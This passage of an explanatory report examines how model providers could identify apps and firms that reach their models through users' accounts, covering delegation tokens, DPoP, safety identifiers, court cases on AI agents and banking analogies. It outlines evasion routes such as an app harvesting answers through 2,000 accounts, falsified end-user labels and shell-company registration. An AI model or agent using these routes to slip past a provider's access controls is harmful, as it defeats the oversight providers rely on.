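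An employee can avoid a gateway by using a personal account at home. Employers also enforce their own rules first. A company worried about leaks will block a tool that copies documents, but it has no particular reason to find out whether the tool's owner is on a model provider's list of excluded companies. The provider can give it one by making the company responsible for such use, as it can with customers in a verified-access tier. Employees lose privacy under a gateway that inspects prompts, because the employer can read them.

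### The server that issues tokens

When a user approves an app, the provider's authorisation server issues the app a token. This server handles the account and the app's registration, but it doesn't receive prompts. It can refuse to issue a token, limit what the token allows or make it expire quickly.

#### Tokens for both the user and the app

*RFC 8693*, an internet standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the app gets a token that identifies only the user, so a service that receives it can't tell the app from the user. In delegation, the token identifies both. *AI Identity* warns that an agent destroys accountability when it reuses its user's token.

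A delegation token for the museum tool might contain the following. The names are invented, and the last field comes from a separate standard.

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.provider.example",   // server that issued the token
  "aud": "https://models.provider.example",  // service that may accept it
  "exp": 1796472000,                         // expires 5 Dec 2026, 12:00 UTC
  "sub": "alice",                            // account holder
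  "act": { "sub": "museum-tool" },           // app acting for her
  "scope": "models.standard",                // what the app may use
  "cnf": { "jkt": "x7Qd..." }                // fingerprint of the app's key
}
```

The provider could make several decisions from this token before reading the prompt:

| Field | Possible decision |
|---|---|
| `sub` | Refuse if Alice's account is suspended |
| `act` | Refuse if the museum tool is banned or has used too much across all accounts |
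| `scope` | Refuse the tool a restricted cybersecurity model, even if Alice may use it herself |
| `aud` and `exp` | Refuse a token that has expired or was meant for another service |
| `cnf` | Refuse a copy sent by a program without the matching key |

The `scope` field would be especially useful for vetted accounts. Alice could keep her reduced refusals for her own work, while every app she connected got standard refusals.

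The token doesn't show who owns the museum tool, so the provider would need a registration record for that. It also doesn't show what happens to the answers, and there the provider would probably have to rely on a contract. Using the token also reduces customers' privacy, because the provider learns which apps each customer uses. RFC 8693 advises including as little personal information as possible and notes that a token can identify the user by a pseudonym.

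#### When an approved app acts for an excluded one

A token can also record a chain of apps. If an excluded firm's tool calls an approved travel service, which then calls the model, the token can list the travel service as the current actor and the tool as an earlier one.

Under RFC 8693, the service that receives the token must base its access decision on the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only. A model endpoint that followed the standard would therefore accept the request even if the token named the excluded firm as an earlier actor, though the provider could investigate afterwards. The authorisation server is the better place to refuse, because the standard lets it decide whether to issue such a token.

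Cancelling a token won't necessarily cancel a second token obtained in exchange for it, because the exchange doesn't create a lasting link between them. Short lifetimes reduce this problem, and one example in the standard uses a token that lasts one minute.

#### Tokens that only one program can use

An ordinary access token works for anyone who has a copy. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, describe a way to tie a token to one program, known as DPoP:

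1. The app creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key.
2. The app signs its request for a token with the private key, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key.
3. The app attaches a new signed proof to every later request. The proof covers the web address, the time and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The provider checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token, and refuses the request if it doesn't.

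A thief who copies only the token can't use it, so a stolen token file would be much less valuable if the private key were stored where the thief couldn't copy it. Malicious code running inside the app is harder to stop, because it can use the key without copying it.

DPoP might not have helped De Swardt, the subscriber with the missing allowance. If someone created new tokens from his session, as he reported, that person could presumably have tied them to their own private key.

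DPoP wouldn't identify apps that reuse Codex's sign-in either. It shows that the program using a token holds the right key, but not which program it is. An app could present Codex's public identifier, create its own keys and receive a properly bound token. DPoP also doesn't prevent deliberate lending, since whoever holds the private key can sign requests on someone else's behalf. In its basic form, the signature doesn't cover the prompt.

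### Proposals for agents that delegate to other agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending these tokens to AI agents. The user would issue a signed credential that lets a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. The design builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, a related standard for signing in.

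One example from South and colleagues is an assistant with separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service can block it from using work documents to fill in a personal form. They mainly had in mind services that agents visit, such as booking sites and patient portals, but a model provider could apply the same idea to a tool that connects with a user's permission.

Later work has concentrated on agents that pass tasks on. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that token exchange can record each hand-over but doesn't automatically reduce the authority that goes with it. If Alice's agent may make 100 model requests and asks a second agent to sort some museums, the second agent might need only three, but someone has to set and enforce that lower limit.

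*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes two existing kinds of token, macaroons and Biscuit, that suit this task. Anyone who holds such a token can add restrictions to it, but nobody can remove them. Alice's agent could add "three requests, today only" before passing the token on. *AIP* (2026) proposes a new protocol that combines such restrictions with proof of identity and a record of each hand-over. No existing system in its survey has more than four of the seven properties that agent identity requires by the paper's own criteria.

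Another aim is to remove one person's access without cutting off others. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system in which an agent shared by several people keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission is still valid. If a provider suspended Alice, the museum tool could keep working for its other users. To ban the tool itself, the provider would have to end every chain that leads to it.

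#### Work at the standards body

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to identify the acting party in different kinds of token. It keeps the app's registration separate from the party using the permission. This would help where many apps share Codex's identifier, if the authorisation server could verify which app it was dealing with. The proposal is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, and its April version expired on November 1.

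*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) deals with longer chains. The June draft defines six profiles, which let a service see the full chain, part of it, or only the current actor. A company might prefer to reveal only the current actor to keep its suppliers confidential, but that option would also hide an excluded firm earlier in the chain.

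Both documents are drafts, not standards. According to *AI Identity*, a NIST project and industry guidelines both identified the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to business use. *Delegation Without Trust* describes each existing component as mature, but says it is an open question whether they can work together to control untrusted agents.

### The provider's model endpoint

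Every request reaches the model endpoint, the address where the provider receives prompts and returns answers. There the provider can see the complete text, the account and any labels that earlier parties have attached, and it can refuse the request, delay the answer or suspend the account. Its decisions depend on how accurate and complete the labels are. If labels are missing, the provider can compensate by reading prompts more closely, but this reduces the user's privacy further.

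#### Identifiers for end users

Developers with their own API accounts can send OpenAI a code for each of their users, called a safety identifier. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells them to hash the user's username or email address, which turns it into a string of characters that doesn't show the original. If one user breaks the rules, OpenAI can block that identifier without blocking the developer's other users.

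The identifiers are optional, but OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that a developer's entire organisation can lose access to certain models over suspicious activity if OpenAI can't tell the developer's users apart. If the developer supplies identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

These codes identify the user when an app uses its own key, which identifies only the developer. In subscription sharing, the app uses a visitor's account, so the provider knows the visitor but perhaps not the app. To know both the user and the app, a provider needs a label for each on every request.

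The developer creates the identifiers, so OpenAI depends on the developer's honesty. A reseller that wanted to protect a customer wouldn't report that customer accurately. Even an honest developer may fail to recognise a blocked person who has signed up again. An identifier doesn't include the person's country or age, so OpenAI can't use it to check compliance with rules about either.

A hashed email address offers less privacy than it may appear to, because anyone who knows the address and the hashing method can compute the same code. If two apps hash the same address in the same way, the provider could also work out that one person uses both. Hashing an internal user number instead, which OpenAI also permits, would make this harder.

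#### Mistakes and delays

OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may flag legitimate research or defensive work. A customer can appeal to have access restored before the seven-day suspension ends, but a week is a long time for a security team dealing with an attack. A blocked safety identifier is worse for the user, because OpenAI says it can't currently unblock one.

OpenAI also has milder measures. It can delay the start of an answer while it runs additional checks, so an innocent user only has a short wait. For customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, OpenAI adds checks that can stop individual requests. Storing less text gives these customers more privacy, but it probably also makes a task split over many requests harder to detect.

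OpenAI requires customers of GPT-6 Cyber, one of its most restricted models, to list the network addresses they will use. This should stop someone who copies a customer's key and uses it from an unlisted address, but not a tool that sends prompts through the customer's own approved computer.

#### An allowance for each app

If requests carry the app's name, the endpoint can also limit the app's total use across all accounts. A provider could start every new app with a low limit and raise it after checking the company. But this would penalise honest apps that grow quickly. A recipe site that suddenly became popular would run out of summaries and have to wait for the provider to review it.

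### One request, traced twice

Suppose the writing tool from the first section belongs to a firm that the provider excludes. At home, Alice connects the tool to her account and asks for help with a letter. The tool then uses the connection to send its own prompt, asking for a worked solution to a maths problem. The firm wants the solution as training data. The tool does the same through 2,000 other accounts. An employee of the firm, listed in the tool's records as user 812, runs the collection.

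In the first version, the provider knows only Alice's account. In the second, it also has accurate labels for the app and the end user.

| Enforcement point | Only the account is known | The app and end user are also known |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The firm publishes its tool without applying to the provider | The provider checks who owns the firm and can reject it |
| Consent screen | Alice approves a writing tool | Alice approves the tool and caps its usage |
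| Host | Forwards the maths prompt as if Alice had written it | Labels the prompt as the tool's |
| Company gateway | None, because Alice is at home | None |
| Authorisation server | Issues a token for Alice | Refuses a token if the provider has rejected the firm |
| Model endpoint | Finds a valid account and a harmless prompt, and answers | Finds user 812 behind prompts from 2,000 accounts, and refuses |

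In the second version, the provider has three good chances to stop the request, but the first two depend on knowing who owns the firm. If the firm had registered through a shell company, it would probably have passed the review and received its tokens, leaving the provider to rely on the endpoint.

The firm could also misreport the end user by labelling each maths prompt as coming from the visitor whose account it used. User 812 would then disappear from the records. The provider would still have the app's name and total usage, but a large total is normal for a popular writing tool. To find the maths problems, the provider would have to examine the tool's prompts, many of which would be private letters from Alice and the other customers.

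## Whose permission counts, the user's or the provider's?

Alice agreed to connect the writing tool to her account, but the provider would have refused access to the firm that owns the tool. US courts have heard similar disputes about websites, where a user gave a third party access and the company running the site objected. Banks raised much the same objection to apps that collected their customers' passwords, and lawmakers eventually intervened.

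### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends. A visitor who clicked "Yes, I do!" let Power create an event, photo or status on their Facebook profile, which often sent their friends a message about Power. More than 60,000 promotional emails went out through Facebook's system.

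Facebook learned of the campaign on December 1 and sent Power a cease-and-desist letter the same day. It also asked Power to join its programme for outside developers, but Power resisted. Facebook blocked Power's network address, but Power switched addresses and carried on until late January. Facebook sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, which punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization".

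The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided the case in 2016 as *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani*, better known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. The judges found that before the letter arrived, Power could reasonably have thought its users' consent was enough, much as someone might let a friend log in to their email. After the letter, Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook. The judges compared this to borrowing jewellery from a friend's safe deposit box, where the bank can ban you from the building for bringing a shotgun even though your friend lent you the key.

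The court held Power liable for hacking because it had received a clear letter and knowingly ignored it. Violating a website's terms of use is not a hacking offence by itself, and neither is getting around a blocked address, because a blocked visitor may not know the reason for the block. The judges threw out damages of about $3 million and told the lower court to count only what happened after the letter. Facebook eventually won about $80,000 and a permanent injunction.

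### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet is a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. When a user asks for something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The requests to Amazon come from the browser on the user's own computer.

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the release. Perplexity chose not to have Comet disclose when its assistant was active, a disclosure that would have let Amazon block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. According to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the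 Platform* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, no court had previously applied the *Power Ventures* approach to AI agents.

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The judges thought Perplexity had probably never accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not need to decide whether it had permission. In their view, the user had accessed them, and the assistant was "a tool, not a person". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access.

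The court did not overrule *Power Ventures*, but noted that the earlier judges had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a commentary by another law firm, Ropes & Gray, concludes that the outcome depended on how Perplexity had built its product. A company whose own servers contact the website might well lose.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law rather than hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.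 If Amazon is right, this could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on how the two companies' computers communicated. That ruling concerned only a temporary ban, so it did not settle the case.

Amazon has reason to try contract law, since the appeals court pointed out that it could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, which collected public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

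A website can also block an agent it recognises. Constantin reports that after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse, its AI assistant, Amazon began blocking Muse the evening before filing the new complaint. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see people's passwords.

### What the two cases mean for model accounts

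Neither case involved access to a model, but both give some idea of how a court might treat such access. An app that stores its users' API keys and calls the provider from its own servers resembles Power. If the provider sent the app's maker a letter clearly telling it to stop and the maker carried on, the users' consent would probably not protect the maker. A desktop app that sends requests from the user's own computer is closer to Comet. With MCP sampling, only the host contacts the provider, so the server's maker could argue even more strongly that it hasn't accessed anything.

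That argument is weaker when the user didn't ask for the work. The judges in *Amazon* described an assistant that carried out its user's instructions. When the writing tool sends the model a maths problem that Alice has never seen, it seems odd to say that she is using the model with the tool's help. The court expressly left open whether a company could control an assistant so much that the company itself gained entry.

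The law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what software makers do for their users. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, he writes that a maker could become legally responsible by crossing an "undefined and currently invisible line". He also asks what the ruling means for users, since Amazon might have claims against them if they are the ones accessing Amazon.

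A model provider could face the same awkward choice. Contract claims work best against people who agreed to the contract. Power had no direct relationship with Facebook, and the maker of an MCP server may have none with the provider. Alice has a contract with the provider, so she is the easiest to hold responsible, even though she may know less about the borrowing than anyone else involved.

The cases also leave open when a company must give a third party access, because they concern only when that access is illegal. A user's permission can help a third party defend itself in court, but it doesn't oblige the provider to serve that third party. Even if Perplexity wins, Amazon may not have to make its store work with Comet.

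### Apps that collected bank passwords

In banking, some governments did create such an obligation. Budgeting apps used to ask customers for their online-banking usernames and passwords. The app then logged in as the customer and copied balances and transactions from the bank's website, a practice called screen scraping that some apps still use.

Screen scraping let people use services their banks didn't offer, but they had to share their passwords with the app, and the bank often couldn't tell the app from its customer. In 2022 a US court approved a $58 million settlement with Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks. Customers had accused Plaid of collecting more data than the apps needed and of using login screens that looked like the banks' own. Plaid denied wrongdoing.

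Banks often prohibited customers from sharing passwords, much as model providers do. The German banking industry's standard terms barred customers from entering their security codes on independent payment services. In 2016, the German competition authority decided that these terms broke competition law because they shut out rivals to the banks' own payment service and security concerns didn't justify the restriction.

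#### Europe's right to use a third party

The European Union had already adopted its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) in 2015, and most of it took effect in January 2018. The directive gave customers with online payment accounts the right to let a regulated company read their account information or start payments for them. A bank can't require that company to sign a contract with it first.

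The company has duties of its own:

- A national regulator has to authorise or register it, and it needs insurance or a similar guarantee.
- It has to identify itself to the bank each time it connects.
- It may use the data only for the service that the customer requested.
- If the customer isn't actively using the service, it may generally read the account no more than four times a day.

Detailed security rules followed in September 2019 and ended screen scraping in which an outside company pretended to be the customer, at least for the payment accounts that PSD2 covers. Most banks built a separate interface for these companies.

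The bank can still refuse an outside company access if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, but it has to report the refusal to the regulator. If a payment made through an outside company was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from that company if it was at fault.

These rules largely stopped banks' commercial interests from limiting which apps customers can choose. A bank can no longer reject a budgeting app just because it competes with the bank's own. The bank also gets the name of the company making each connection and a regulator to complain to, both of which it lacked under screen scraping.

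#### The unfinished US rule

The US has a similar right on paper. Section 1033 of a 2010 financial reform law requires financial companies to give consumers their own data on request, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The law's definition of a consumer includes an agent or representative acting for an individual.

The CFPB's rule, issued in October 2024, required banks to share data with apps that customers had authorised, and prohibited banks from charging for this. Apps could collect only what they reasonably needed for the service and had to ask customers for permission again after a year. They could not sell the data or use it for targeted advertising.

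Banks sued on the day the CFPB finished the rule. They argued, among other things, that Congress had not meant "representative" to include any company with a customer's consent. The CFPB then decided to rewrite the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred it from enforcing the old one in the meantime.

In early August 2026, the Trump administration was reviewing the CFPB's new open-banking proposal, according to Berry's *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026). The CFPB planned to let banks charge third parties for data access, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reports that experts expected either the banks or the apps to sue, depending on the fees. As of mid-August, the CFPB had not published the proposal.

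The dispute over fees resembles the one over Claude subscriptions. A right to connect an app is of little use if the bank can charge fees high enough to force the app to close, but a bank that can't charge at all has to pay for traffic that benefits another business.

### Banks that reach other banks' services through a third

Correspondent banking is a closer parallel for identity checks than open banking, which deals mainly with a customer's own data. A small bank (the respondent) that can't make dollar payments itself may open an account with a large bank in New York (the correspondent). If the respondent lets a third bank send payments through the same account, the third bank has a nested account. The correspondent then handles money for a bank it may never have examined, and for that bank's customers.

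A dishonest bank could use this arrangement to get services that the New York bank would have refused it. A model provider is in a similar position to the New York bank when an app with an approved account passes on prompts from an excluded company.

#### What the correspondent has to know

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, expects the correspondent to understand the respondent's business, reputation and supervision. The FATF also expects the correspondent to assess the respondent's controls, find out whether it offers nested accounts, watch for payments that don't fit the expected pattern, and ask the respondent about them.

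But the correspondent does not have to check each of the respondent's customers. The FATF clarified this in 2016 guidance, after many banks had come to believe otherwise. Each bank checks its own customers, and the correspondent checks whether the respondent does so properly. If the respondent's customers can use the correspondent account directly, the correspondent must also satisfy itself that the respondent has checked those customers and can provide information about them on request.

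US law also bars American banks from keeping correspondent accounts for foreign shell banks, which have no physical presence in any country and generally no supervised parent. American banks must take reasonable steps to ensure that a respondent isn't passing their services on to a shell bank, and they must keep records of who owns a foreign respondent unless its shares trade publicly. For some higher-risk foreign banks, they must also find out whether other foreign banks use the account and, where appropriate, which ones.

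The shell-bank rule is very close to what a provider would need against capability laundering. It bars one kind of party from using the service, directly or indirectly. It also requires reasonable steps, which is more realistic than requiring a guarantee that no shell bank will ever gain access.

#### What happens when banks are too cautious

Checking respondents costs money, and fines for mistakes can be enormous. Many banks decided that small respondents weren't worth the cost and risk and closed their accounts, a practice known as de-risking. Rice, von Peter and Boar, writing for the Bank for International Settlements in 2020, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. Low profits, as well as caution, contributed to this decline.

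Small island states, charities working in conflict zones and companies that send migrants' money home were among those affected. Some had to pay more or send payments through more banks. Others turned to cash or unregulated services, which makes payments harder to trace and defeats the purpose of the checks.

A provider could make the same mistake by refusing every small app whose owners are hard to verify. The hobbyist behind a museum tool would lose access, while a well-funded company could keep it by hiring lawyers and setting up a respectable-looking subsidiary. Some of the rejected developers would probably go to unofficial resellers, whose customers are even less visible to the provider.

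### Which parts carry over to model access?

Most duties that banking law places on intermediaries could apply to apps that borrow model access. Providers could adopt several by contract, without a new law.

| Rule in banking | Possible version for model access |
|---|---|
| An app identifies itself to the bank at each connection | Every request carries the app's name as well as the account holder's |
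| An app may use data only for the service the customer requested | An app may not keep answers for distillation or resale |
| An app may read an account only a few times a day without the customer | An app gets a small allowance for prompts sent while the user is away |
| A correspondent assesses how a respondent checks its customers | A provider assesses how a partner app checks the businesses it serves |
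| A correspondent asks about unusual payments | A provider asks a partner who was behind a suspicious group of prompts |

The limit on use while the user is absent would be a particular problem for the writing tool, which benefits from sending its own prompts at those times. But to enforce the limit, the provider would have to trust the app to report whether the user was present, or find a way to check.

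International payment messages normally include the names of the payer and the recipient, so a correspondent bank can check them against a list of banned parties. AI providers can't run the same check on most prompts, because they don't include the name of the company that will receive the answer, although the technical records of responsibility described earlier could add it.

Banks can also lose their licences. A respondent bank that lies to its correspondent may have to answer to its regulator, and so may a European budgeting app that misuses data. The maker of an MCP server generally has no comparable regulator.

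#### No equivalent right to lend a model

The customer's right to choose an app under PSD2 and section 1033 applies to financial accounts. Neither law gives ChatGPT or Claude subscribers a right to let other companies use their plans, so whether they may do so still depends on each provider's terms.

There are good reasons not to assume lawmakers would create one. Bank records already exist and describe the customer's own affairs, so sharing them costs the bank fairly little. A model's answer has to be generated on the provider's computers each time, and it may have nothing to do with the subscriber. A budgeting app uses Alice's transactions for information about Alice, but an app that borrows her model access can be used to ask about anything, including how to break into somebody else's network.

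The best argument for a right to delegate is the complaint about lock-in that developers have made against Anthropic. The German decision of 2016 shows that an authority doesn't need a special law on delegation to strike down terms that shut out rivals. The authority would probably have to weigh the provider's security reasons, which could be stronger for a restricted cybersecurity model than for recipe summaries. Limiting the right to ordinary models and identified apps would avoid some of the danger but leave open who pays.

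### Does any law require providers to identify the people behind an account?

US law doesn't appear to generally require model providers to verify customers' identities or find out who writes the prompts sent through customers' accounts. The ID checks at Anthropic and OpenAI are mostly the companies' own policy. The EU's AI Act gives makers of general-purpose models duties such as documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessment, but it doesn't require them to check customers' identities.

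Since January 2023, China has required companies that offer "deep synthesis" services, which include text generators, to verify their users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card. Like Anthropic's ID check, this requirement covers only the account holder.

American sanctions give providers a reason to look beyond the account holder. US companies generally may not supply services, directly or indirectly, to people and firms whose assets the Treasury has blocked, or to firms at least half owned by them. The Treasury can fine a company that does so unknowingly. But the law doesn't prescribe a particular identity check. Anthropic's ownership rule also goes much further than sanctions do, because most Chinese companies are not on the Treasury's sanctions list.

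Export controls also cover some uses of cloud computing. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know a customer will use advanced chips to train AI for certain military or weapons purposes in countries such as China. The warning doesn't require companies to identify every customer.

#### The cloud identification proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for US cloud companies. The companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the people who ultimately own a corporate customer, make sure that their foreign resellers ran similar checks, and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

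The proposal rested on two presidential orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. President Biden's order of October 2023 added the reports on AI training, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule by the autumn of 2025.

Even a final rule might not have covered borrowed model access. The proposal concerned services on which customers can run software they choose, such as rented servers, whereas someone who sends a prompt to Claude is using software that Anthropic chose. The rule might have required Amazon to identify a foreign company that rented its computers, but it would not have covered a company that sent prompts through other people's Claude accounts.

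#### Remote access to controlled technology

US export controls have a related gap: they restrict shipping advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for some remote use of controlled technology by foreigners. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and it then needed the Senate's approval.

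The bill would give the department a new power. It would not itself require identity checks, but a company that needs a licence to serve some customers has to find out who its customers are. It is unclear how far the bill would apply beyond rented hardware. A borrower who collects Claude's answers never controls the chips that produce them, so the department might have to extend its rules to model services.

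California nearly adopted a narrower duty in 2024. A bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a very large model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The requirement would not have covered customers who only asked questions of a finished model.
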